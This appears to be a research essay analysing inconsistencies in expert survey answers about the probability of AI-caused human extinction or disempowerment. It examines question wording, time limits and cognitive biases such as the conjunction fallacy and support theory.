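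Comments from the 2021 respondents show how much their answers depended on how they read the questions. One gave 50% to the question about deployers' intentions but added that the figure would be more like 15% on the most plausible narrow reading. Another gave 10% to the question about too little safety research and only 5% to the one about deployers' intentions. This respondent explained that a truly massive research effort might fix failures of coordination between people, which can ruin the future even if every AI system does what its deployers want. That makes the two answers coherent, though they would conflict if safety research only helped make AI systems do what people intend.

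The two surveys are poor evidence that AI safety researchers share the inconsistency found in ESPAI, because they had different respondents, answer formats and definitions, any of which could have raised the 2021 answers. Unlike ESPAI's results, theirs can't be used to calculate a minimum share of inconsistent respondents.

Another part of the 2020 survey gives a better idea of what consistent answers might look like. Clarke and colleagues asked respondents to assume that an existential catastrophe due to AI had occurred, and to say how likely each of several scenarios was to have caused it. In three of these, AI systems pursue goals that people didn't intend, and humans lose some or all of their influence over the future. The other options were war, deliberate misuse and a category for everything else. Each answer is a fraction of the total probability of catastrophe due to AI, so nobody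 can rate a single cause above that total.

The median respondent to the 2020 survey gave the three scenarios about unintended goals a combined 50%. If the ESPAI respondents divided the risk in the same way, their average answer for loss of control would have been about 8% (half of the 16.2% for any cause) rather than 19.4%. This is only a rough guide, because the 2020 respondents were specialists in AI risk, they disagreed widely (each scenario got at least 70% from at least one person), and their median confidence in their estimates was 2 on a scale from 0 to 6. But if ESPAI respondents attribute even a modest share of the risk to misuse or war, the wording raised their loss-of-control answers by more than the 3.2-point gap.

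## Catastrophe within 100 years compared with catastrophe at any time

The answers to the 100-year question are no higher than the any-cause answers, so they are consistent with the containment rule, unlike the loss-of-control answers. In 2023 the median was 5% for both questions. The mean was 14.4% for the 100-year question and 16.2% for the any-cause question, and the shares of respondents giving at least 10% were 41.2% and 47%, respectively.

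But people who ignored the time limit would also satisfy this rule, because they would give the same number to both questions. Satisfying the rule therefore doesn't show that the limit lowered people's answers as much as it should have.

### How little risk the answers leave for later

The means leave 1.8 percentage points, a ninth of the total risk, for AI catastrophes after the first 100 years (from 2123 onwards). Someone who gave both means as answers would think humanity has an 85.6% chance of avoiding an AI catastrophe until 2123 and, if it does, only about a 2% chance (1.8 out of 85.6) of one ever happening after that.

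The gap between the means has a standard error of about 1.1 percentage points, so its 95% confidence interval runs from slightly below zero to 3.9 points. The means alone therefore don't establish that the time limit lowered the answers. The shares of respondents who answered at least 10% are better evidence that it did, since they differ by 5.8 points, with a confidence interval from about 1 to 10. Even a gap of 3.9 points between the means would put only a quarter of the total risk after the first 100 years.

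For comparison, suppose the risk were the same every year. If the yearly risk is r, the chance of a catastrophe within T years is

1 − (1 − r)^T.

A 14.4% chance in 100 years corresponds to a yearly risk of about 0.16%, or 1 in 640. The total then grows as follows.

| Time allowed | Chance of catastrophe at the same yearly risk |
|---|---|
| 100 years | 14.4% |
| 114 years | 16.2% |
| 200 years | 26.7% |
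| 500 years | 54% |
| 1,000 years | 79% |
| No limit | 100% |

At this rate the total passes the any-cause mean of 16.2% only 14 years into the second century.

The table treats 14.4% as one person's answer, but respondents disagreed widely, and high answers have less room to rise. At a constant yearly risk, 5% in one century becomes 9.75% in two, while 80% becomes only 96%. In general, an answer of p becomes 2p − p². The group's average for two centuries, calculated from the published mean and standard deviation, is about 22%. That is lower than 26.7% but well above 16.2%, so if respondents took "no time limit" literally, as a group they can't have expected the yearly risk to stay constant for even a second century.

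### When most of the risk could come early

The rules of probability don't require the yearly risk to be constant. Assuming a constant risk is reasonable for asteroid impacts, but the danger from AI may be greatest when people first build systems capable of overpowering humanity. If that goes badly, the catastrophe would follow soon afterwards, but otherwise humanity may end up with lasting safeguards.

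In a simple model of this view, the danger comes with the arrival of one technology and is equally large whenever it arrives. The share of the total risk that falls within the century is then the chance that the technology arrives within the century divided by the chance that it ever arrives. This share must be 89% (14.4 out of 16.2) to match the survey means.

If the technology is HLMI, 89% is plausible. In the 2023 forecast, HLMI had a 50% chance of arriving by 2047, 76 years before the 100-year period ends. But the survey also asked about the *full automation of labor*, the point at which machines could do every occupation better and more cheaply than human workers. That didn't reach a 50% chance until 2116, seven years before the period ends. If the danger comes with full automation, and full automation will certainly happen eventually, only a little over half of the risk falls within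 the 100 years. The 100-year mean should then have been a little over 8% instead of 14.4%.

The model leaves out some reasons why the risk might come early. People who expect powerful AI soon may also be the most worried about it, which would put more of the group's average risk in this century. Powerful AI could also be safer if it arrives later, because there would be more time to prepare.

The risk could also continue into later centuries. Each new generation of AI systems could bring new ways to lose control, and people could use AI to make engineered viruses in the 23rd century as well as in this one. Anyone who gives a 2% chance to all later centuries combined must therefore be very confident that safeguards, once in place, will hold permanently (or that something else will end humanity first). Some researchers may well be that confident, but it's a strong view for the average respondent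 to hold.

### How much wording changes the forecast dates

Whether the small gap is reasonable depends on when respondents expect powerful AI, and their answers about that change greatly with the wording of the question. HLMI and full automation of labor are nearly the same event. Occupations consist of tasks, so machines that can do every task better and more cheaply than people should be able to do every occupation too. Full automation should therefore come no later than HLMI, but in each of the three surveys the forecast for full automation was more than 60 years later.

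| Survey | Even odds of HLMI | Even odds of full automation | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2016 | 2061 | 2138 | 77 years |
| 2022 | 2060 | 2164 | 104 years |
| 2023 | 2047 | 2116 | 69 years |

Grace and colleagues don't know what causes the difference. Only the HLMI question included the assumption that science would continue without major disruption, so people who expect wars or other disruptions might give later dates for full automation. Respondents also considered several specific occupations before they answered about all of them, which may have brought difficult cases to mind. In the preprint, Grace and colleagues add two possible misreadings. Respondents may have thought of physical work when asked about occupations but not when asked about tasks, or they may have dated full automation by when employers would adopt the machines, although the question was only about when the machines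 could be built.

The format of the question also affects the answers. As in 2022, respondents asked for a number of years expected HLMI sooner than those asked for a probability. In 2023, the combined forecast reached a 50% chance of HLMI after 17 years for the first group and 34 years for the second. Both groups were asked how the probability of HLMI rises over time, so their results should have been about the same. The 17-year difference is larger than the 13-year shift in the combined forecast between 2022 and 2023, which Grace and colleagues present as one of their main findings.

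All of the risk questions ask for a probability. Nobody has asked ESPAI respondents to name the year by which the chance of an AI catastrophe reaches 5%. The HLMI results suggest that their answers could imply a quite different risk for the same century than the probabilities they give when asked directly.

Some respondents gave a higher probability for a shorter time span than for a longer one, such as 50% within 10 years but 30% within 20. These are the 196 people whose answers Grace and colleagues removed from the 2023 data, though elsewhere in the same article they put the number at 206, with 555 such answers. Few of the 17,793 sets of dates and probabilities the researchers checked contained the mistake, but about 7% of participants made it at least once. In the smaller 2022 survey, 38 participants did.

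Many of the respondents who gave falling probabilities may have misunderstood the format. Someone who puts 50% on the first ten years, 30% on the next ten and 20% on the period after that has a coherent forecast, but the survey required running totals. Another 117 answers that the researchers removed suggest this misreading, because the three probabilities in each added up to 100% and all came from people who had given falling probabilities elsewhere. So the removed answers are weaker evidence of poor reasoning about time than the shifts in dates, which affected the forecasts of whole groups.

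### What happens in political forecasting

Psychologists have studied the same problem in forecasts of political events. The psychologist Philip Tetlock and the journalist Dan Gardner describe an experiment from early 2012 on the Assad government in Syria. One randomly chosen group of forecasters estimated the chance that the government would fall within three months, and another estimated the chance for six months. Ordinary forecasters said 40% for three months and 41% for six. *Superforecasters*, people with exceptional records in forecasting tournaments, said 15% and 24%.

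This example is unusually extreme. On the other questions in that research, ordinary forecasters did give higher probabilities for longer periods, but the increases were too small.

Tetlock, Karvetski and colleagues examined much longer periods in *Long-Range Subjective-Probability Forecasts of Slow-Motion Variables in World Politics*, which they wrote up in 2022 and 2023. In 1988, 13 people estimated the chance that various countries would declare themselves nuclear powers within 5, 10 and 25 years, and 34 people did so in 1997. The 1997 group also forecast changes to national borders. On average, the probabilities were 4 percentage points higher for 10 years than for 5, and 8 points higher for 25 years than for 10.

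These forecasters clearly paid attention to time, but most of those who gave at least 10% for the first five years raised their later forecasts by less than a constant risk would require. They may have stayed too close to their first number, or they may not have expected the risk to be constant. The AI survey has the same ambiguity.

In 1997 the forecasters also estimated the chance that someone would use nuclear weapons in combat within 10, 25, 50 and 100 years. The table compares their average answers about nuclear weapons and about Assad with the probabilities that a constant risk would give.

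| Forecasters | Event | Shorter period | Longer period | Longer period at constant risk |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary forecasters | Fall of Assad government | 40% (3 months) | 41% (6 months) | 64% |
| Superforecasters | Fall of Assad government | 15% (3 months) | 24% (6 months) | 28% |
| Non-experts | Use of nuclear weapons | 13% (10 years) | 42% (100 years) | 75% |
| Experts on nuclear proliferation | Use of nuclear weapons | 5% (10 years) | 40% (100 years) | 40% |

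The experts' two averages fit a constant risk almost exactly, while the non-experts' average rose much less. The close fit is partly luck, because there were only 11 experts, they had to answer in steps of 10 percentage points, and averages of forecasts needn't follow the formula even if each person's forecasts do. But the table shows that insensitivity to time varies widely between groups, and that people with relevant skill or knowledge can largely avoid it.

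AI researchers have relevant knowledge too, but their survey did less to help them answer consistently. Tetlock and colleagues asked each person about every period and reminded them that the risk can't be lower over a longer period. Each ESPAI respondent saw only one version of the risk question, so they had no other period to compare it with. In this respect they were more like the people who answered about Assad.

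Tetlock and colleagues suggest why a single question might produce this insensitivity. People may judge how strongly a situation tends towards an outcome, for example how aggressive a government is, and then convert that impression into a number instead of estimating a probability. The impression is the same whether the question covers five years or 25. Similarly, a researcher who considers advanced AI somewhat dangerous might answer 5% whether or not the question includes "within the next 100 years".

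### What the equal medians can show

The time limit may have affected answers even though both medians were 5%, since the share of respondents who gave a probability of at least 10% differed by 6 points.

The 100-year limit may also have affected the lowest answers. The interquartile range was 19.9 points for the 100-year question and 19 points for the any-cause question. If the upper quartile was 20% for both, a likely value because it is round, the lower quartiles were 0.1% and 1%. The limit would then have substantially lowered the answers of the least worried researchers without changing the median.

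The medians suggest that typical respondents did not both expect a constant yearly risk and take the any-cause question to cover all future time. If they had, a 5% risk for the first century would grow to nearly 10% after two centuries and keep growing, so the any-cause median would be far above 5%.

The equal medians could have several other explanations. Typical respondents may think nearly all of the danger falls within the next 100 years, so that their two estimates, say 5% and 5.3%, both round to 5%. They may have overlooked the time limit, or assumed that a question without one was still about the next few decades. They may also have repeated an earlier answer, since everyone had already answered the overall-impact question, which also has a median of 5%.

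The public data could help separate these explanations. An analyst could compare answers to the two versions of the risk question among respondents who expect HLMI only after 2123. If these people connect the danger with HLMI and pay attention to time, their 100-year answers should be much lower than their any-cause answers. The comparison might be imprecise, because only about a quarter of respondents got the 100-year question and few of those may expect HLMI so late.

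A new survey could ask another random group about the next 20 years. If the danger comes with HLMI, less than half of the risk falls in the first 20 years under the 2023 forecast, because HLMI doesn't have a 50% chance of arriving until year 24. Respondents who consider the time limit should then give much lower answers for 20 years than for 100, while a group that overlooks it would again have a median of about 5%.

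## "Extremely bad" outcomes compared with extinction or disempowerment

The survey gives human extinction as an example of an "extremely bad" outcome, so people who expect HLMI to arrive should give that category at least as much probability as they give to extinction or disempowerment. In 2023, however, the mean was lower for "extremely bad" (9.0%) than for the any-cause question (16.2%) or the 100-year question (14.4%). The share of respondents who gave at least 10% was also lower, at 38% for "extremely bad" compared with between 41% and 51% for the three explicit questions.

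This reversal does not appear in the medians, which were 5% for both the overall-impact question and the any-cause question. Grace and colleagues mention only that the 38% is "somewhat lower" than the other shares. The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz called the figures "a direct contradiction" in *AI Impacts Survey: December 2023 Edition*.

The 7.2-point difference is too large to be explained by chance. Its standard error is only about 0.8 points, even if the "extremely bad" answers vary as widely as the any-cause answers. Much of the difference is among the most worried respondents. According to Grace and colleagues, one respondent in ten put at least 25% on "extremely bad", while a quarter of the loss-of-control group gave 29% or more.

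### A gap that opened between 2022 and 2023

In 2022 the mean was 14% for "extremely bad" outcomes and 15.7% for extinction or disempowerment from any cause. The 1.7-point gap is smaller than its standard error of about 2 points, so the 2022 survey gives no real evidence of a reversal. The gap widened in 2023 because the "extremely bad" mean fell by 5 points while the any-cause mean rose slightly. AI Impacts' *How bad a future do ML researchers expect?* (2023) gives the average answers for all five outcomes in 2022, and AI Impacts' *2023 Expert Survey on Progress in AI* (2023) gives them for 2023.

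| Outcome | Mean, 2022 | Mean, 2023 | Median, 2023 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Extremely good | 24% | 23% | 10% |
| On balance good | 26% | 29% | 25% |
| More or less neutral | 18% | 21% | 20% |
| On balance bad | 17% | 18% | 15% |
| Extremely bad | 14% | 9% | 5% |

Most of the lost probability went to the neutral and mildly good outcomes. Very high answers for "extremely bad" probably also became rarer in 2023, when only about 10% of respondents put at least 25% on it. In 2022, 9% had put at least 50% on it, up from 3% in 2016.

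It isn't clear why this happened. If researchers had simply become less worried, their answers to the any-cause question should have fallen too. In 2023, AI Impacts changed the order of some questions. It also asked about half of the respondents, chosen at random, to rate their concern about scenarios such as misinformation and inequality before the overall-impact question. Thinking about those milder harms may have led people to give less weight to extinction. An analyst could check this by comparing the "extremely bad" answers of the two halves.

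The median for "extremely bad" was 5% in the 2016 and 2022 surveys, but 2% in a 2019 survey of NeurIPS and ICML authors that used the same five outcomes.

### What would reconcile the 2023 means

The 2023 means could still be consistent, because only the overall-impact question tells respondents to assume HLMI. Treat the two means as one person's answers, and let h be that person's probability that HLMI will ever exist. By the weighted-average formula given earlier, futures with HLMI can supply at most 9.0 × h of the 16.2 percentage points. Futures without HLMI must supply the rest, so

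P(catastrophe if HLMI never exists) ≥ (16.2 − 9.0h) / (1 − h).

The table shows this minimum for several values of h, and the same calculation for the 2022 means and the 2023 loss-of-control mean.

| Chance that HLMI ever exists | Any cause, 2022 | Any cause, 2023 | Loss of control, 2023 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 17% | 23% | 30% |
| 75% | 21% | 38% | 51% |
| 90% | 31% | 81% | Impossible |
| 95% | 48% | Impossible | Impossible |

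"Impossible" means that the minimum is above 100%. For the 2023 any-cause mean, this happens once the chance of HLMI passes 92%.

The survey had no question about whether HLMI would ever exist. But the combined 2023 forecast reached 50% by 2047, so the average respondent presumably thinks HLMI has more than a 50% chance of existing eventually, at least if nothing disrupts science. The relevant minimum is therefore above 23%, perhaps far above.

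Like the formula, the calculation assumes that respondents see extinction or permanent disempowerment as extremely bad. It also ignores differences between respondents. If the people most worried about HLMI are also the most certain that it will come, futures with HLMI can account for more than 9.0 × h points, up to 9.0. If they account for the full 9.0, the minimum drops from 81% to 72% when the average chance of HLMI is 90%, and from 23% to 14% when it is 50%.

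### Catastrophe before HLMI

Someone could coherently believe in something like an 81% chance of catastrophe without HLMI, absurd as it sounds, because the futures without HLMI include every case in which less capable AI wipes out humanity first. For example, someone might be sure that HLMI will arrive unless an AI catastrophe prevents it, give such an early catastrophe a 7.9% chance, and put the risk at 9% if HLMI does arrive. The total risk is then 7.9% plus 9% of the remaining 92.1%, or 16.2%.

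HLMI is also a demanding standard. An AI system could be very dangerous and still fall short of it, for example by being worse than people at plumbing. So some researchers may well expect much of the danger to come before HLMI.

As an explanation of the averages, though, this doesn't fit well with the change between the surveys. The same calculation for 2022 gives a 2% risk before HLMI and a 14% risk if it arrives. Respondents would have had to quadruple their estimate of the early risk in about a year while cutting the later risk by a third, even though the forecast date for HLMI moved 13 years closer, leaving less time for an early catastrophe. The small 2022 sample weakens this objection. The 95% confidence interval for that year's gap runs from about −2 to 6 points, so its upper end is compatible with an early risk of 6%.

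### Disempowerment that isn't "extremely bad"

When answering the explicit questions, respondents may also have counted some kinds of disempowerment that they wouldn't call extremely bad. If HLMI is certain to exist, at least 7.2 of the 16.2 percentage points of catastrophe probability (44%) would have to fall in the other four categories. "On balance bad" could include that much, since its mean is 18%.

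Respondents may have understood the phrase as AI Impacts intended but not minded the outcome so much. A commenter on Mowshowitz's post suggested that the answers would be consistent if some people think severe disempowerment is good. The commenter later noticed that they had misread which questions Mowshowitz was comparing, but the idea applies here. Someone who imagines benevolent machines running a prosperous world might call that future good even if humans could never take back control.

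Another possibility is that respondents read "similarly permanent and severe disempowerment" loosely. Strictly, "similarly" requires a loss about as permanent and severe as extinction, but a respondent in a hurry might include any lasting loss of influence, such as a future in which automation leaves most people economically powerless. That scenario worried 47% of the respondents who rated it, and many of them might classify it as "on balance bad" rather than "extremely bad".

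Either reading becomes more plausible if respondents were mostly thinking of disempowerment. AI Impacts acknowledges that the share for literal extinction is unclear and may be low. Some respondents mentioned other risks in their written comments, and in AI Impacts' experience, researchers often express more concern about problems other than extinction. It adds that "extinction" may bring to mind different causes than "disempowerment", so shortening the result to "risk of extinction" could mislead people about the causes as well as the outcome.

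A 2022 forecasting study by Karger and colleagues provides a little evidence, because it included a question about extinction alone. The median AI expert gave a 3% chance that AI would drive humanity extinct by 2100, lower than the ESPAI median of 5% for extinction or disempowerment within 100 years. But the study covered a shorter period and different experts, and the confidence interval for its median runs from 0.5% to 10%, so the comparison can't be used to separate extinction from disempowerment in the ESPAI answers.

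Grace and colleagues suggest that the similar answers to the two types of question may mean that most of the "extremely bad" outcomes respondents imagined were extinction or comparable disempowerment. AI Impacts had made the same guess after the 2022 survey. The reasoning is sound when the narrower event is nearly as probable as the broader one, because little probability is then left for anything else, and it roughly fits the 2022 means. In 2023, however, subtracting the any-cause mean from the "extremely bad" mean leaves −7.2 points for all other extremely bad outcomes, including economic collapse and long dictatorships, so the difference can't be used to infer what respondents put in the category.

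Both readings also have trouble explaining the change since 2022. The two questions were worded the same way then, but only 11% of the catastrophe probability would have had to fall outside "extremely bad", compared with 44% in the later survey. The gap grew by 5.5 points, about 2.5 times the standard error of that change, so sampling error alone probably doesn't account for it.

In a future survey, researchers could ask one random group for the probability of extinction and another for the probability of extinction or disempowerment. They could then ask the second group which of the five overall-impact categories disempowerment belongs in. The difference between the groups' probabilities would give an estimate of how much of the combined probability comes from disempowerment alone, and the follow-up question would show whether people consider disempowerment extremely bad.

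### Five outcomes or a single estimate

The two questions also differ in format. On one, people divide 100% among five outcomes, so a higher number for "extremely bad" leaves less for the others. On the any-cause question, they don't have to say what happens in the remaining cases.

Fox and Clemen (2005), in *Subjective Probability Assessment in Decision Analysis*, showed that people's probabilities shift towards an equal split among the events a question lists. They suggest that people start from an *ignorance prior*, which treats every listed event as equally likely, and then adjust too little for what they know. For example, an ignorance prior gives each of ten candidates in a competition a one-in-ten chance of winning (*Revisiting partition priming in judgement under uncertainty*).

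The phrasing of a question can change the starting point even without a list. *The Autocorrelated Bayesian Sampler* describes an experiment that asked about the same event in two ways. Some people judged the probability that "Sunday will be hotter than any other day next week", which suggests two possibilities, and their answers shifted towards 1/2. Others judged the probability that the hottest day of the week would be Sunday, which suggests seven, and their answers shifted towards 1/7.

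In the AI survey, the any-cause question suggests two possibilities (catastrophe or no catastrophe), so an equal split would give each 50%. The overall-impact question lists five outcomes, so an equal split would give each 20%. Both formats should therefore raise low probability estimates, but the any-cause format should raise them more.

A simple model gives an idea of how strong the effect would have to be. Clemen and Ulu (2008), in *Interior Additivity and Subjective Probability Assessment of Continuous Variables*, treat a judged probability as a mixture of a person's real support for an event and an equal share. If the equal share has weight w and the person would otherwise give the catastrophe a probability of b, then

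answer = (1 − w) × b + w × (equal share).

Suppose b is the same for both questions. Since the equal shares differ by 30 points, a weight of 24% produces the 7.2-point gap. The means then imply a b of about 5.5%:

- any cause: 0.76 × 5.5% + 0.24 × 50% = 16.2%
- "extremely bad": 0.76 × 5.5% + 0.24 × 20% = 9.0%.

The model has two adjustable numbers and only two means to fit, so the exact match is not evidence for it. The model also can't be right for every respondent. With a weight of 24%, nobody would answer less than 12% on the any-cause question, yet half of the group answered 5% or less. The effect would have to be strong for some people, perhaps those who answer 50% when they have no idea, and weak for most others.

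Fox and Clemen found a smaller effect among people who knew more about the subject, although even leading experts in decision analysis were susceptible. If this effect caused the gap in the AI survey, the gap should be smaller among researchers who had thought more about the social impacts of advanced AI. But those who had thought about it "a lot" or "a great deal" had a median of 5% for "extremely bad" and 9% for the explicit questions, while those who had thought about it little had a median of 5% for both. This is only weak evidence against the explanation, because medians are coarse and people who have thought more about a topic don't necessarily know more about how it will turn out.

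The format was also the same in 2022, when the gap was much smaller. Dividing outcomes into categories may contribute to the 2023 gap, but it doesn't explain why the gap grew. It also doesn't explain why respondents gave higher answers to the question about loss of control than to the question about any cause, since both questions ask for a single number.

AI Impacts could measure the effect of the question format by asking a random group of respondents for the probability that HLMI's overall impact will be extremely bad, without asking about the other four outcomes. If their mean answer were close to 16% instead of 9%, the format would account for most of the gap.

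### Comparing each respondent's two answers

Of the 2,778 respondents in 2023, 2,704 answered the overall-impact question and 2,637 answered one of the explicit questions. At least 2,563 people therefore answered both, and an analyst could compare their two answers. At least 1,247 answered both the overall-impact question and the any-cause question.

The published work still seems to lack this comparison, since Grace and colleagues discuss the answers of whole groups. Anyone could make the comparison with the public data.

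An analyst would start with the any-cause group and subtract each person's "extremely bad" answer from their any-cause answer. Only a positive difference can be inconsistent. In this group, 47% gave at least 10% on the any-cause question and 38% did so for "extremely bad", so at least about 9% must have reached 10% only on the any-cause question, which makes their difference positive. The individual answers would show the actual share, and whether the gap comes from many small differences or a few very large ones.

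Whether a positive difference is consistent depends on how likely the person thinks HLMI is. About half of the people who forecast HLMI had to give the number of years until its probability reached 90%. Anyone who gave a finite number therefore thinks HLMI has at least a 90% chance of existing eventually, if science continues without major disruption. For these people, the highest consistent any-cause answer is 10 percentage points plus nine-tenths of their "extremely bad" answer, which assumes that every future without HLMI ends in an AI catastrophe. Someone who answered 5% for "extremely bad" could give at most 14.5% on the any-cause question. Because AI Impacts assigned the questions at random, roughly 400 people in the any-cause group should have received this version of the HLMI question.

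People above the limit aren't necessarily inconsistent, because they may expect a disruption that prevents HLMI. But the analyst can calculate how likely they must think that disruption is. A person who answered 5% for "extremely bad" and 50% for any cause would have to believe there is at least a 47% chance that HLMI never exists, even if they thought all of those futures would end in an AI catastrophe.

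The same data could help to separate the explanations for the gap:

- If respondents fear AI that falls short of HLMI, the differences should be larger among those who expect HLMI late.
- If they see disempowerment as only moderately bad, people with large differences should tend to put more on "on balance bad".
- If the format is responsible, many of the large differences should come from people who answered 50% on the any-cause question and gave each of the five outcomes about 20%.

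The overall-impact answers could also make the test of the loss-of-control reversal more precise. Some of the difference between the any-cause and loss-of-control groups may arise because one group happened to get more worried people. Both groups answered the overall-impact question, so an analyst can use those answers to adjust for this. If the correlation between a person's two answers is 0.6, for example, the adjustment would reduce the standard error of the 3.2-point gap from about 1.2 points to just under 1.

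The existing data can't separate the effect of wording from the effect of order, because everyone answered the overall-impact question first. A new survey could separate the two by reversing the order for a random half of its respondents.

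## Why a narrower event can draw a higher number

The reversal between the loss-of-control and any-cause questions is unlikely to be due to chance, and the clustering of answers at 5% and 10% only exaggerates it. When the reversal first appeared, AI Impacts' *2022 Expert Survey on Progress in AI* (2022) suggested that it came from the *representativeness heuristic*, a shortcut in which people judge how probable something is by how well it matches a typical case. Psychologists have proposed several other explanations for answers like these, including some in which respondents make an error and others in which they answer a different question from the one the researchers meant to ask.

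Most of the experiments compare an event B with the conjunction "A and B". The conjunction can't happen without B, so anyone who gives it the higher probability breaks the containment rule, an error psychologists call the *conjunction fallacy*. The loss-of-control question also describes a conjunction, since humans must fail to control AI and that failure must cause a catastrophe.

### A cause that makes the story easier to imagine

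The standard example is Linda, a fictional 31-year-old woman who is outspoken and bright, and who studied philosophy and cared deeply about social justice as a student. Most people think Linda is more likely to be both a bank teller and an active feminist than to be a bank teller. Tversky and Kahneman think people judge by how closely Linda resembles each kind of person, and she seems more like a feminist bank teller than like bank tellers in general.

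The AI questions contain nothing like Linda's biography, but Tversky and Kahneman found the same error when the added detail was a possible cause. They asked 115 students whether a man picked at random was more likely to have had a heart attack, or to have had a heart attack and be over 55. The second option was chosen by 58%. When another version paired one man's heart attack with the age of a second, unrelated man, the error rate fell to 29%. So about half of the errors seem to depend on the link between age and heart attacks.

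Their test on professional forecasters is closer to ESPAI because it used a split sample. It took place in July 1982 at a forecasting congress in Istanbul, with 115 participants, most of them professional analysts. One group estimated the probability that the United States and the Soviet Union would completely suspend diplomatic relations in 1983. The other group estimated the probability of both a Soviet invasion of Poland and a complete suspension of relations that year. Both groups chose from nine options that ran from less than 0.01% to 50% or more.

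The geometric mean of the answers was 0.14% for the suspension alone and 0.47% for the invasion and suspension together. Very high answers raise a geometric mean less than they raise an ordinary mean. For example, the geometric mean of 0.1% and 10% is 1%, while the ordinary mean is about 5%. Chance would produce a difference this large less than one time in a hundred.

The essay *Conjunction Fallacy* points out that each group saw only one statement, so nobody could have taken "suspension" to mean "suspension but no invasion". Similarly, ESPAI respondents who got the any-cause question had not seen the loss-of-control question, so they had no reason to think AI Impacts wanted them to leave out loss of control.

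The forecasters' question joined its two events with "and", which a careless reader might take to mean that either event was enough. ESPAI's question has one event "causing" the other, which rules out that reading. Tversky and Kahneman had also used the "causing" form, with students, three months before the forecasters' study. One group estimated the chance of a flood in North America that drowned more than 1,000 people, and another estimated the chance of a Californian earthquake "causing a flood" with that many deaths. The geometric means were 2.2% for any flood and 3.1% for a flood caused by an earthquake, which is 1.4 times as high. In ESPAI, the loss-of-control mean was 1.3 times the any-cause mean in 2022 and 1.2 times in 2023. The comparison is rough because ESPAI's figures are arithmetic means, but a gap of that size would not be unusual in this literature.

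Tversky and Kahneman found that naming a cause tends to have this effect when the cause explains the event well, seems fairly likely in itself, and would not have come to mind anyway. They asked students to rank, by likelihood, several possible findings of a police investigation into a businessman. Half of those who read that he "killed one of his employees to prevent him from talking to the police" ranked this above his being a drug addict. Only 23% did so when the statement left out the motive.

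Loss of control is a clear explanation of how AI might end humanity, and many researchers find it fairly likely. Respondents probably vary in whether they would have thought of it without being prompted. Someone who has followed the debate about AI risk will think of it as soon as they read "human extinction", while someone who works on medical imaging may first think of weapons, or of nothing in particular. If this explanation is right, the gap should be smaller among respondents who have thought a lot about the social impacts of advanced AI, which an analyst could check in the public data. The gap should also appear for other plausible causes, so a question about terrorists using AI to engineer a virus might draw a higher number than the any-cause question.

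The 100-year answers also fit this explanation. That question adds a time limit but no cause, so it gives respondents no extra scenario to imagine, and its mean was lower than the any-cause mean.

### Support theory

Tversky and Derek Koehler later proposed a more general account in *Support Theory* (1994). According to this theory, people attach probabilities to descriptions of events rather than to the events themselves, so the same event can get two different probabilities under two descriptions. Brenner and Koehler (1999), in *Subjective Probability of Disjunctive Hypotheses*, set out the formula. If s(A) is the *support* for description A, meaning how strong the evidence for it seems, and B describes the alternative, then

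judged probability of A = s(A) / (s(A) + s(B)).

A more detailed description of an event usually has more support. In Brenner and Koehler's example, "Joe will fly to Miami this year for business or for pleasure" describes the same event as "Joe will fly to Miami this year", except that it leaves out trips for any other purpose. The longer version may bring to mind a reason for travelling that the reader had overlooked, or make a known reason seem more important. Psychologists call adding this kind of detail *unpacking* a description.

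Let W stand for catastrophe from any AI cause, C for catastrophe from loss of control, and O for catastrophe from other AI causes. In the version of the theory that Rottenstreich and Tversky published in 1997, the supports obey

s(W) ≤ s(C or O) ≤ s(C) + s(O).

Neither inequality keeps s(C) below s(W). Suppose a respondent to the any-cause question has 10 units of support for a catastrophe and 90 against, and so answers 10%. On reading the loss-of-control question, they think of arguments they had overlooked, and their support for C alone is 12. If the support against is still 90, they answer 11.8% (12 out of 102). Going from the 2023 any-cause mean of 16.2% to the loss-of-control mean of 19.4% would take about 25% more support for the narrow description than for the broad one.

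But the theory doesn't require a reversal. If the support for C were 7 and the support for O were 5, the inequalities would still hold and the respondent would answer about 7% on loss of control. Support theory does predict that separate judgments of the parts will add up to too much. Brenner and Koehler report this pattern in many studies, among experts as well as other people. For instance, when each of several murder suspects might be the only culprit, people's separate estimates of guilt add up to more than 100%.

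Later experiments found that unpacking can also lower a probability estimate. *Typical versus atypical unpacking and superadditive probability judgment* (Sloman, Rottenstreich and colleagues, 2004) compared descriptions such as "does business with a European country" with versions that named a few countries and added "or some other European country". Naming typical examples made no difference, but naming untypical ones lowered the estimates. The researchers had predicted the drop, reasoning that people already think of typical cases when they read a general description, so naming an untypical case draws their attention away from likelier ones. Existing support theory can't explain either result.

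These findings complicate the explanation of the AI reversal. If loss of control is the typical AI catastrophe, respondents to the any-cause question were already thinking of it, and the two questions should have drawn about the same answers. For the loss-of-control question to draw higher ones, its wording had to add something that many respondents would otherwise have overlooked or underrated. Someone who considers AI very dangerous might still give a low number for an atypical cause, such as a faulty AI system in a nuclear early-warning network.

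### The chance of catastrophe if humans do lose control

A respondent might also estimate the wrong probability. The loss-of-control question refers to "human inability to control future advanced AI systems" almost as if it were a fact, so a hurried reader may take the inability for granted and estimate only how likely it is to end in catastrophe. The any-cause question has the same grammar, but nearly everyone expects AI to advance, so assuming the advances hardly changes the answer.

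Suppose every researcher believes that there is a 20% chance of humans losing control and a 40% chance of catastrophe if they do. The probability of a catastrophe from loss of control is then 8% (40% of 20%). Other AI causes add 2 points, for a total of 10%. If one respondent in ten reads the question as conditional and answers 40%, while the rest answer 8%, the mean is

0.9 × 8% + 0.1 × 40% = 11.2%.

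This is above the any-cause mean of 10%, although all of these researchers hold the same coherent beliefs.

The share of respondents who would have to be conditional readers to explain ESPAI's 2023 means depends on what those readers answered and on what the loss-of-control mean would have been without them. The table uses two values for the mean without them, 16.2% if respondents expect every AI catastrophe to come from loss of control and 12% if they attribute a quarter of the risk to other causes.

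| Average answer of conditional readers | Share needed if the mean would have been 16.2% | Share needed if the mean would have been 12% |
|---|---|---|
| 40% | 13% | 26% |
| 60% | 7% | 15% |
| 80% | 5% | 11% |

Misreading on this scale is plausible in a long survey, and it would explain much of the pattern in the answers. Replacing the any-cause answers of a random tenth of the 2023 respondents with 48% raises the mean from 16.2% to 19.4%, the same as the actual loss-of-control mean. The share who give at least 10% rises from 47% to about 52%, close to the actual 51.4% for loss of control, so the median moves from 5% to 10%. The upper quartile rises to what had been the 83rd percentile. A small group of misreaders would be enough to produce this match, but the match doesn't prove that people misread the question. The 48% was chosen to fit the mean, and a milder shift among more people could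 have similar results.

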